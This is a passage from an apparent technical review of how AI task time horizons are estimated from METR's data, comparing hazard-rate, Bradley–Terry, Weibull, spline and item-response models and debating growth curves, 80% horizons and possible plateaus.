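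Ord's account explains why METR found nearly the same doubling time for the 80% horizon as for the 50% horizon. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the horizon at any success rate doubles every seven months.

### Hilton's alternative: the hardest part of a task

Longer tasks are more likely to contain one very hard part, and Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* assumes that this part decides the outcome. A Bradley–Terry score is a rating used for contests such as chess. If two players have scores *A* and *B*, the odds that the first wins are *A* to *B*.

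Hilton imagines that the task draws *n* random numbers and the AI model draws *m* from the same distribution. The model succeeds if the largest number of all is one of its own. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of success is *m*/(*m* + *n*). If *n* is proportional to human time, this becomes

*p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*)

which is exactly METR's logistic curve with the slope fixed at ln 2, or 0.69. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

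Hilton tested the predicted slope by running METR's code. The fitted slopes for the 14 AI models ranged from 0.49 to 0.78 and averaged about 0.6. Hilton attributed the shortfall from the prediction to noise in the human times, which flattens the curves. Noise probably explains only part of the shortfall, since the rough correction for random errors in the human times changes the slopes by about 3%. The penalty that METR's code still contained also flattened the curves a little.

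Ord replied that he liked Hilton's approach but found it more natural to think of a model as facing a series of challenges of varying difficulty and having to pass them all. He called the constant hazard a first approximation and expected something better to replace it. Hilton accepted that both accounts are incomplete, since Ord's leaves out models' ability to recover from small errors and Hilton's own leaves out failures on parts that aren't the hardest. Hilton recommended keeping the two-parameter logistic curve for now.

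### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Ord's expectation came true in early 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he gave up the constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve adds one parameter to the exponential:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

With *k* = 1 the hazard is constant, and with *k* below 1 it appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. The estimates for AI models hardly changed over the years, so progress had shifted the curves toward longer tasks without changing their shape much. When that happens, the doubling time is similar at every success rate.

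The table compares the three formulas for an invented model with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| | Constant hazard | Bradley–Terry | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 71% | 67% | 63% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 0.4% | 11% | 9% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
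| 99% horizon | 104 seconds | 73 seconds | 6 seconds |

The Bradley–Terry and Weibull curves are almost the same for tasks of one to 16 hours, where a few dozen tasks would hardly be enough to distinguish them, but their 99% horizons differ twelvefold. Ord reports that in METR's data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, though the logistic curve fits slightly better overall. The data can't show which curve is right. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than TH1.1 has in total.

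The constant-hazard model did better on mathematics. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) used 50 problems from a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming, and measured problem length by the times of the five fastest human solvers. After they grouped the problems, the exponential curve implied by a constant hazard explained a median of 92% of the variation in success (on a log scale) across the 22 AI setups with the most data. Grouping makes a high figure easier to reach because it averages out much of the difference between individual problems. Holmes and Schmitt call the support moderate.

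A Weibull estimate below 1 doesn't prove that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours, each with a constant hazard. Overall success falls to 50% at an hour and a half. At eight hours it is still 25%, but a constant hazard with a 90-minute half-life would predict 2.5%. The risk seems to fall with length only because the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that differences between tasks can produce any logistic curve with a slope of up to 0.69, even when each task has a constant hazard. Zhao also simulated data with constant hazards and got a Weibull estimate of 0.53.

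Repeated runs of the same task help show how the hazard changes during a task. If it is constant within each task, succeeding twice in a row should be as likely as succeeding once on tasks twice as long. If it falls, the equivalent tasks are more than twice as long, and if it rises, they are less than twice as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. The main analysis indicated a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models on TH1 and nine of the ten on TH1.1. But when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, none of the ten TH1.1 results remained statistically clear.

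The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao checked a similar assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple calculations. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain had 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These chains differ greatly from METR's software tasks, but they show that length can make a task harder from the start. Researchers cannot distinguish this effect from a risk of failure that rises during the task if they only have success rates for whole tasks. Estimating the 50% horizon requires neither explanation, but a forecast of how reliably a model will complete much longer or shorter tasks depends on the shape of the curve.

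### METR's comparison of the curves

Barry's note is the broadest comparison of success curves on METR's own data. It shows that the penalty on steep slopes lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Both effects made progress look faster. If the correction had reduced Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left the first GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time since 2023 would have risen from 131 to about 138 days.

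Barry then tried eleven alternatives to the usual logistic fit. Some had thicker tails or allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, some gave less weight to individual surprising results, and others, such as local regression and splines, assumed no fixed formula. Depending on the fit, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Horizons for other models generally varied less. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Even if a 35% reduction applied to Opus 4.5 and not to the first GPT-4, the doubling time since 2023 would rise only to about 145 days.

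Barry tested each curve by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the results he had left out. The logistic curve with the same slope for every model had the lowest error on both of his measures. He concluded that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than it is worth, which agrees with Hilton's prediction that the slopes should be similar. The Weibull curve, local regression and most of the other logistic versions predicted about equally well, which is further evidence that METR's data can't determine the curve's exact shape.

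Errors in the human times could matter more for the strongest models than the choice of curve. The longest times are probably overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. Barry added noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated backward to estimate the horizons without noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes under the usual fit, but only from a little over 8 hours to 7 hours 51 minutes under the shared-slope fit. Barry considers the correction very uncertain and says the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. It made little difference for models before Opus 4.5, so it would mainly slow the most recent part of the trend.

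As a simpler check, he also treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours. Barry infers that the long horizons are not due to a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths. However, any horizon above eight hours is then an extrapolation, because no task is counted as longer than that.

The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. METR's confidence intervals, which mainly reflect which tasks are in the suite, often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and most of the alternative fits stayed inside them. A different curve also can't help if human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI models, which Barry names as the other main source of uncertainty. He deferred statistical models that estimate this difficulty separately from human time, an approach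 Nguyen and Fithian have since taken.

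## Replacing human time with estimated task difficulty

In a 2026 note for METR, Barry guessed that estimating task difficulty separately from human time would probably not move the horizons outside METR's confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian published such an estimate in October 2026, and some of the resulting horizons fell outside those intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's public results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, which METR sorts into 79 families. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost steadily with each doubling of human time, as METR's method assumes.

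### From a straight line to a curve

Their starting point, which they call the baseline, is METR's logistic curve with one slope for all models. For model *j* and a task of human time *t*,

logit *p* = αⱼ − β·log₂(*t*)

Nguyen and Fithian, like Barry, found that this version predicts held-out results better than METR's headline method. It did better on 11 of their 12 measures, so they compared their own models with it.

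In the baseline, a task's difficulty is simply log₂(*t*). Going from one minute to two adds exactly as much difficulty as going from eight hours to 16. Model 1 drops this assumption and keeps the rest:

logit *p* = αⱼ − β·*f*(log₂(*t*))

Here *f* converts human time into difficulty. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that is made of joined polynomial pieces and can level off but never fall. A model's 50% horizon is the human time at which *f* equals αⱼ/β. Barry also tried monotone splines, but he fitted a separate one to each AI model's results. Nguyen and Fithian fit a single *f* to all 26 models' results, so every model's successes and failures help determine its shape.

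Model 1 still treats two tasks of the same length as equally difficult. Suppose that two tasks each take people ten minutes, but every model since GPT-4 has solved one of them and only the latest models have solved the other. Their human times are identical, yet one is clearly more difficult for AI. Model 2 allows for this by means of item-response theory (IRT), which test designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together from the answers. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, had already fitted an IRT model to METR's data. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, each task *i* has a latent difficulty θᵢ:

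logit *p* = αⱼ − β·θᵢ

θᵢ = *f*(log₂(*t*ᵢ)) + family effect + task effect

All tasks in a family share the same family effect, while each task has its own task effect. Both effects average zero, and the fit estimates their typical size at each task length. If a whole family is easy for AI, the family effect accounts for this, so Model 2 doesn't need METR's rule of giving less weight to tasks from large families. The fitting procedure alternates between using the current *f* to improve the estimates of difficulty and ability and using those estimates to improve *f*.

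Nguyen and Fithian get a success curve from Model 2 by averaging the predicted success rate over the range of difficulties that tasks of a given length can have. The 50% horizon stays where *f* equals αⱼ/β, because easier and harder tasks balance there. The 80% horizon depends on how wide the range is, since a model needs a larger margin of ability to succeed at 80% of tasks when some of them are unusually hard.

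### Why six runs are not six pieces of evidence

METR's usual fit treats a model's repeated attempts at a task as independent. Six independent runs would all end the same way about 3% of the time if the model had a 50% chance of success on the task, and 53% of the time if it had a 90% chance. Averaged over all the models and tasks, the baseline predicts that about 60% of the sets of runs would all end the same way, but 83% did.

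GPT-5's results in METR's tests fit this pattern. On most tasks near its horizon, the model either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. A 50% success rate therefore mostly means that the model can do half of the tasks, and running it again on the same task provides little new information.

Some of this agreement arises because some tasks are unusually easy or hard for every model, and Model 2's latent difficulties capture that part. Model 2 accounts for the rest with a parameter ρ, the correlation between runs of the same model on the same task. By the standard formula for correlated observations, *n* runs contain as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, six runs would count as 1.7 independent runs and twelve would count as 1.8. The correction reduces the influence of tasks that a model attempted many times. Barry had tried a milder version,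 equivalent to fixing ρ at 0.1, which makes six runs count as four.

### Predicting tasks the fit has not seen

A more flexible curve always fits its training data at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on held-out tasks. They divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. Keeping each family in a single group prevents a model from being tested on tasks from families it was fitted to, which would give it an unfair advantage.

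They scored the predictions in four ways. The log score, like METR's fitting method, heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The other two scores evaluate only the 50% and 80% horizons.

For the 80% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds 0.8 to the score, and a success on a longer task adds 0.2. A task on which the model succeeds exactly 80% of the time adds an expected 0.16 per run whether it lies below the horizon (0.2 × 0.8) or above it (0.8 × 0.2). Easier tasks add less below the horizon and harder tasks add less above it, so the expected total is lowest when the horizon falls where the model's success rate crosses 80%. Because the score is noisy at any one success rate, Nguyen and Fithian averaged it over rates from 75% to 85% for the 80% horizon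 and from 45% to 55% for the 50% horizon.

Each of the four scores had three versions: one weighted every task equally, one weighted every family equally, and one used METR's compromise between the two. Models 1 and 2 both had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12 measures. These results aren't independent, because every measure uses the same runs and the Brier score itself combines horizon scores at all success rates. But they show that the improvement doesn't depend on a favorable choice of score or weighting. Model 1 differs from the baseline only in the shape of *f*, so letting the line bend is enough to produce the improvement.

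Much of the gain came from six models whose METR horizons are between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Their new 50% horizons differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's 95% intervals. But for most individual models, the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling all 26. For the strongest models, the three success curves are nearly identical. The refit therefore changes METR's estimates for models from 2023 and 2024 more than those for recent models.

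### The flat region from 2 to 30 minutes

The baseline fits those six models poorly because it uses a straight line over a range where difficulty barely changes. Nguyen and Fithian show this by grouping tasks of similar length and plotting each model's actual success rate alongside the fitted curves. Models 1 and 2 level off where the data do, but the baseline does not. The error bars in these plots are too narrow because they treat repeat runs as independent, so the held-out predictions are better evidence for the bend.

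Even those predictions come from a single suite. The SWAA tasks are all shorter than those in the flat region and the RE-Bench problems are much longer, so nearly all the tasks in that region must come from HCAST. The bend could reflect how METR chose or timed HCAST's shorter tasks rather than anything general about AI. *BRIDGE* (2026), which applied IRT to several benchmarks, reported that latent difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Both results can be right, because a straight line can fit well over a wide range and still miss a flat stretch within it.

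On METR's chart, a jump from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. In Model 1, a model's ability α must rise by β times the increase in *f* between the old horizon and the new one:

gain from 3 to 30 minutes = β·[*f*(log₂ 30) − *f*(log₂ 3)]

gain from 30 minutes to 5 hours = β·[*f*(log₂ 300) − *f*(log₂ 30)]

The first gain is much smaller than the second because *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If *f* were a straight line, the two gains would be equal.

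As an invented example, suppose *f* rises by 0.1 per doubling in the flat region and by 1 per doubling above it, and β is 0.6. Ability grows by 1.03 log-odds a year, which gives a seven-month doubling time when *f* is straight.

| Jump in the 50% horizon | Increase in difficulty | Necessary gain in ability (log-odds) | Time at a steady pace | Better model's success rate at the old horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
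| 3 to 30 minutes | 0.33 | 0.2 | 2.3 months | 55% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 2.0 | 23 months | 88% |

In the last column, the first jump, from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, raises a model's success rate on 3-minute tasks from 50% to only 55%.

The same reasoning gives a more general formula for the doubling time. If ability grows by γ a year, the horizon *h* after *y* years satisfies α + γ*y* = β·*f*(log₂ *h*), and near any given length it doubles every

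β·*f*′/γ years

where *f*′ is the increase in difficulty per doubling of human time at that length. With a straight line, *f*′ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier β/γ. With *f*′ at 0.1, the horizon would double every three weeks without any change in the pace of AI progress.

A flat region also makes horizons hard to measure. With the invented numbers, an error of 0.1 log-odds in a model's ability changes its horizon by 12% above the flat region but by a factor of about three inside it. This matters for METR's trend since 2023, which starts with the first GPT-4 at about three minutes. Roughly half of the doublings between that model and Claude Opus 4.5 lie in the flat region. If the trend depended only on those two models, a factor-of-two error in the first GPT-4's horizon would change the doubling time by about 20 days. A trend that starts well below two minutes and ends well above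 30 minutes is much less sensitive to such errors, because *f* is nearly straight at both ends.

### Ability scores and horizons

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities, αⱼ, leaving human time out of the final step. They call these Rasch abilities, after the Rasch model, the form of IRT in which all test items share one slope. To put them on METR's chart, they converted each ability to 2^(*u* + *v*αⱼ) minutes and chose the constants *u* and *v* to match METR's horizons as closely as possible.

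The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale. If the horizons had a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical discrepancy would be about 14%. The abilities from Model 2 are visibly closer to METR's horizons than Model 2's own horizons are.

The formulas show how this can happen. In the baseline, the logarithm of the horizon is αⱼ/β. In Model 2, αⱼ/β is only a level of difficulty, and converting it to human time requires inverting *f*. METR's method in effect skips this conversion. Its estimate of αⱼ/β is still good because it draws on a model's results on every task, and the flat region covers only some of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the coincidence was not inevitable. It would not have occurred if *f* had been further from a straight line.

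They conclude that METR's method may be measuring ability while expressing it in minutes. For a model in the flat region, the number of minutes can be wrong even though the model's position relative to other models is about right. They would not call such a number a time horizon, but still consider it a valuable measurement.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart. If the horizons are rescaled abilities, a straight line on the chart's logarithmic axis means ability has risen at a steady rate. The near-match also makes it unlikely that the flat region explains METR's shorter doubling times for recent years. A flat region can make horizons jump while ability rises steadily, but only if the horizons are calculated with the bent curve. METR uses a straight one, so if its horizons grow faster, the abilities that track them must be rising faster too.

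Ability estimates can be interpreted without human time, since a gain of 1 log-odds multiplies a model's odds of success on any given task by about 2.7, wherever the model started. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and few people could say whether a gain of 2 log-odds ought to worry them. METR used human time to try to make such gains easier to understand.

### Predictiveness and comparability

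Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's approach as a case of what they call capability anchoring. An analyst estimates how difficult tasks are for AI, relates those difficulties to an outside property of the tasks, such as human time, and reports each model's ability as a value of that property. When they did these steps in sequence, fitting a plain Rasch model and then a spline, the result was nearly as good as Models 1 and 2.

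The reported time horizon means what readers take it to mean only if the tasks represent real work, a single ability per model and a single difficulty per task describe the results well, and human time is meaningful and well measured. Most earlier critics, including Witkin, questioned one of these conditions. Nguyen and Fithian assume that these conditions hold and examine two others.

*Predictiveness* is how well human time predicts how difficult tasks are for AI, and therefore whether models succeed. When it is low, a model with a much longer horizon than another is barely more likely to succeed on any task between the two horizons, as in the hypothetical jump from 3 to 30 minutes.

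*Comparability* means that the same ratio between two horizons represents the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian find that METR's suite lacks comparability even though its overall predictiveness is high. Human time predicts success well across the whole range but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase there can't represent the same difference in ability as it does elsewhere. Low predictiveness was already a known problem in other kinds of work, such as the video-understanding questions that METR tried in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian believe that nobody had discussed comparability before.

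They propose two plots for checking these properties. One, the time-to-difficulty conversion plot, has human time on the horizontal axis and latent difficulty on the vertical axis. Each task is a point, the curve *f* runs through the points, and a band around the curve shows how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A dashed line shows the slope at which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. Where *f* is at least as steep as this line, human time predicts difficulty well. Where *f* is flat but the points are widely scattered, either difficulty is hard to predict or human time is the wrong predictor.

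Each point on this plot is an estimate that combines the results of every model that attempted the task with the difficulty Model 2 predicts from the task's length. The results largely determine a point's position when some models solve the task and others don't. If no model solves it, the results show only that the task is hard, so the point's position depends heavily on the prediction from *f*. Close alignment among the hardest tasks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

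The conditional success plot shows models' predicted success rates, on a log-odds scale, against their release dates. It has seven curves, for tasks of 15 seconds, 1 minute, 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. Widely separated curves indicate good predictiveness, and uneven gaps between them indicate a comparability problem. Each task length is about four times the previous one, so the baseline always spaces the curves almost evenly and can't reveal such a problem. With the more flexible fit, the 4-minute and 15-minute curves are close together. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at every task length. The plot can also serve as a record of progress, though exponential growth is harder to see on it than on METR's chart.

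### Tasks longer than a day

Nguyen and Fithian warn against assuming that the nearly straight part of *f* continues beyond the 30 hours that TH1.1 covers. For longer tasks, *f* could have another flat region or an unusually steep one. They sketch a hypothetical curve that bends again after one day, and note that their plots would show the bend but checks based on a straight-line model would not.

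By the formula above, if each doubling of task length beyond one day added half as much difficulty, the time horizon's doubling time would fall from seven months to three and a half, even if ability kept growing at the same rate. If each doubling added twice as much difficulty, the doubling time would rise to 14 months, and progress would seem to slow.

Six weeks after their paper appeared, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results with longer tasks. The update also included more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *f* could bend if the kind of task changes at the top of the range, because a week of open-ended work may not relate to a day of programming as a day of programming relates to an hour. The human times for the long tasks are also partly estimates, and neither diagnostic plot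 could distinguish long tasks that are easy for AI from tasks whose times someone had overestimated. Nguyen and Fithian suggest similar checks for new fields such as robotics, where they think human time may not be the best yardstick.

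## Rival growth curves and the dispute over 80% horizons

Nguyen and Fithian let the relation between human time and difficulty curve. Jonas Moss's earlier analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), kept that relation straight and let the growth of AI ability over time curve instead. METR's straight trend line assumes exponential growth, and Moss asked whether other growth curves fit the same results and what they would imply for the coming years.

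### One model instead of two stages

Where METR estimates the horizons first and the trend afterwards, Moss estimated abilities, difficulties and the trend together, using item-response theory. For model *j* and task *i*,

logit *p* = *a*ᵢ·(αⱼ − θᵢ)

θᵢ = constant + κ·log₂(*t*ᵢ) + task effect

αⱼ = *g*(release date) + model effect

As before, αⱼ is the model's ability, θᵢ is the task's latent difficulty, and κ is the difficulty that each doubling of human time adds. The new quantity *a*ᵢ is the task's discrimination, or how sharply success depends on ability. If *a*ᵢ is high, strong models nearly always succeed and weak ones nearly always fail. METR's headline method lets this slope vary by model rather than by task. The task effect works as in Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2, and the model effect similarly lets two models released on the same day differ in ability. The function *g* is the growth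 curve.

METR's second stage gives every horizon estimate equal weight, however uncertain it is, whereas a joint model gives an AI model less influence on the trend if its results leave its ability uncertain.

The Bayesian method starts with priors, which are probability distributions over each unknown's possible values, and updates them with the data. AI coding tools chose the priors. Moss thought the priors looked reasonable but didn't test how much they affected the results. If the model and priors are right, each 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

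When *g* is a straight line, the doubling time is 4.3 months (credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). METR's figure for TH1.1 since 2023 is also 4.3 months, so the two-stage procedure doesn't seem to have distorted the rate. Moss fitted the run results directly, so the penalty on steep slopes in METR's old fitting code can't explain the agreement. But Moss's fit is still a reanalysis of the same tasks.

Moss warned that the interval is too narrow because the model treats human times as exact. ErnestScribbler later found that allowing for errors in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

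### Four curves that agree about the past

Moss tried four shapes for *g*. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years under each, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. AI Futures, a forecasting group, has associated the 125-year threshold with an AI that can automate coding.

| Growth of ability | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
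| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | Faster or slower than exponential | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

A month here apparently means about 730 calendar hours, rather than the roughly 167 hours a person works in a month. If it meant 167 hours, the linear curve would put the best horizons at less than an hour in late 2025, when they were already several hours. On the linear curve, models would reach a working month of 167 hours about nine months before the date the table gives for a month.

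Moss compared the curves using ELPD-LOO (expected log pointwise predictive density, leave-one-out). This score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the statistical model would assign to each result after learning from all the others, so a higher score means better predictions. The four curves scored within about six points of each other. Across the roughly 3,200 combinations of 14 AI models and 228 tasks, six points is about 0.002 per combination, or a typical difference of 0.2% in the predicted probabilities.

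This near-tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the growth curve has almost no influence on the prediction. If the calculation leaves out GPT-5's result on one task, GPT-5's results on the other tasks still show how able it is. A stricter test would leave out every result from the newest models and predict those results from the older models' results.

The data also covered a short period. METR had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models on TH1.1. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, commented on Moss's post that most of the alternative curves probably wouldn't fit the trend since 2019, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to do best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined TH1 and TH1.1 data. The scores were even closer, within about three points, though this test has the same weakness.

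Including models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet puts a kink in the trend that a single smooth curve doesn't fit well. Moss suggested two straight lines that meet around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but didn't fit them to the data. Epoch AI, a research institute, has looked for an acceleration using METR's horizons and other measures.

The power law allows growth to speed up or slow down, and the fit favored speeding up. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, as the hyperbola for human-relative horizons does. The estimated date barely moved from the prior, so the data provided almost no information about it.

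Preferring one of these curves therefore requires other knowledge about AI or tasks. Cotra gives one possible reason to expect acceleration. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually breaks into smaller pieces. If all long projects did, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and its horizon would rise sharply. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. The divisibility of long projects also makes a 125-year horizon hard to interpret, since few tasks of that length would be a single piece of work.

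### What an 80% horizon measures

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons overstate what models can do by roughly a factor of ten. This claim depends on a distinction between two horizons that are the same at 50%. The typical horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the model solves 80% of tasks picked at random from those of that length. The names *average-task horizon* and *random-task horizon* are easier to keep apart.

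Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty. For tasks of the same length, its chance is 99% if the task is three units of log-odds easier and 17% if it is three units harder. When all three kinds are equally common, the model solves only 65% of them, because the 63-point drop on hard tasks outweighs the 19-point gain on easy ones. The tasks must be shorter for the overall rate to reach 80%.

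Moss's refit gave very different values for the two horizons. Kwa read the figures from the original post's chart and was fairly sure they were for Claude Opus 4.5.

| AI model | Average-task 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Random-task 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 48 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 minutes | 42 minutes | 5 minutes |

Moss argued that users should care about the random-task horizon, since they don't know in advance whether a task is unusually hard. According to the post, METR roughly computes the average-task horizon instead. Moss admitted that a random-task horizon of about six minutes for the best models sounded short, but was willing to believe it.

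Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task horizon. When METR fits its curve, the results for one-hour tasks include every run on every task of about that length, easy or hard. METR never calculates an average difficulty, so it cannot calculate an average-task horizon. Kwa added that the 80% figure was originally an afterthought.

Kwa expected METR's figure to be too low, if anything, because errors in the human times flatten the success curve and so shorten the 80% horizon. Removing those errors should raise METR's 42 minutes toward the true random-task horizon. Ignoring real differences in difficulty as well would raise it further, to the average-task horizon. By this reasoning, the random-task horizon for Opus 4.5 should be between 42 and 110 minutes, not five minutes.

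Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the random-task definition was the right one. He had built his own Bayesian model, and for recent leading models it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Most were still within METR's uncertainty. (He first wrote that they were half as long, and corrected this after a reader questioned it.)

Barry suspected that the two models differed because of tasks for which METR has only an estimated human time. He had heard that only about 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time, among tasks that had both. Moss treated all tasks alike, so a task with a bad estimate looked unusually easy or hard, which made difficulty seem more variable. Barry handled the estimated tasks separately and calculated horizons only for tasks with measured times. Moss found this explanation plausible but hadn't looked closely at how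 METR obtained the times.

It may not explain the whole gap. In Moss's fit, a task one standard deviation harder than average was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. In the extreme case where a model always solves tasks below a certain difficulty and never solves harder ones, solving 80% of random tasks means managing those up to 0.84 standard deviations harder than average. Its random-task horizon is then shorter than its average-task horizon by a factor of 4.7^0.84, or 3.7. The difference is smaller when outcomes are less clear-cut, so the gap of 22 for Opus 4.5 probably has another source. One possibility is Moss's discrimination values, because models sometimes fail tasks with low discrimination even when the tasks are very short. Barry noted that horizon calculations have to account for this when a statistical model lets discrimination vary by task.

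Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR computes the average-task horizon, but denied that METR's figure is a random-task horizon. Moss argued that a random-task horizon would require averaging explicitly over the differences between tasks, so METR's number must be "something else entirely." In the updated post, Moss still says that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

Kwa and Barry have the better argument. A curve fitted to pooled results from easy and hard tasks already describes the average success rate at each length. The main danger is that the logistic curve has the wrong shape, and later work has tested that. Across Barry's alternative curves, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of two, not ten. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly averaged over differences in difficulty, and for the strongest models their success curve was almost the same as the simple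 logistic one.

Even if Moss were right about the 80% horizons, the error would affect their level, not their growth rate. On the linear curve, the random-task horizon reaches one month in October 2030 and 125 years in August 2034, in both cases 20 months later than the average-task horizon. On the quadratic curve, the delay is 10 or 11 months because the horizon is growing faster by then.

### The case for a plateau

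Moss's saturating curve fitted about as well as the others, and Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that growth may in fact level off soon. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they claim that METR's data don't support exponential growth even over short periods. They later presented the argument at ICML, a machine learning conference, under the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In both versions, they say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

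Ge and colleagues object that METR compared its exponential trend in detail with only two alternatives, a straight line and a hyperbola. METR's original paper also mentioned a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that begins almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling. The paper placed the curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, far in the future. Ge and colleagues say METR gave no numbers to justify ruling out the sigmoid. They add that METR fitted its trend line to the estimated horizons as if they were the true ones.

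METR answers on its web page that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It also says that fitting a sigmoid to only the early part of the curve is unreliable, because small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. If *h* is the horizon and *K* the ceiling, a sigmoid grows at the rate

d*h*/d*y* = *r*·*h*·(1 − *h*/*K*)

where *y* is time in years and *r* is the initial growth rate. When the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%. A doubling time of 4.3 months would have become 4.8 months, which is still inside Moss's credible interval. This makes it hard to estimate a ceiling, but also hard to rule one out. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* mocks the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, although it grants that this is technically true. The slogan doesn't say when the bend will come.

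Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the TH1 horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection point on June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. The curve is typically within about five minutes of the measured horizons, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released two months after the inflection point, had a horizon of 137 minutes. The curve therefore can't have been much above 137 minutes in June, so its ceiling is at most about four and a half hours.

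That close fit depends on measuring errors in minutes, whereas METR measures them on a logarithmic scale. Errors in minutes come almost entirely from the newest models. If the curve gave GPT-2 a horizon a thousand times too short, the error would be about two seconds. On a logarithmic chart, a sigmoid is steepest at the beginning and then flattens, so its doubling time can never get shorter, whereas METR's measured doubling times have shortened since 2019. A sigmoid that matches 2025 must therefore be badly wrong about the early years, but this hardly affects its score when errors are measured in minutes.

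Their more elaborate model tries to explain the changes in pace. It separates base ability, which comes from larger models and more data, from the reasoning ability that companies began to train with o1:

*h* = γ₁·*b*(*y*)·(1 + γ₂·*r*(*y*))

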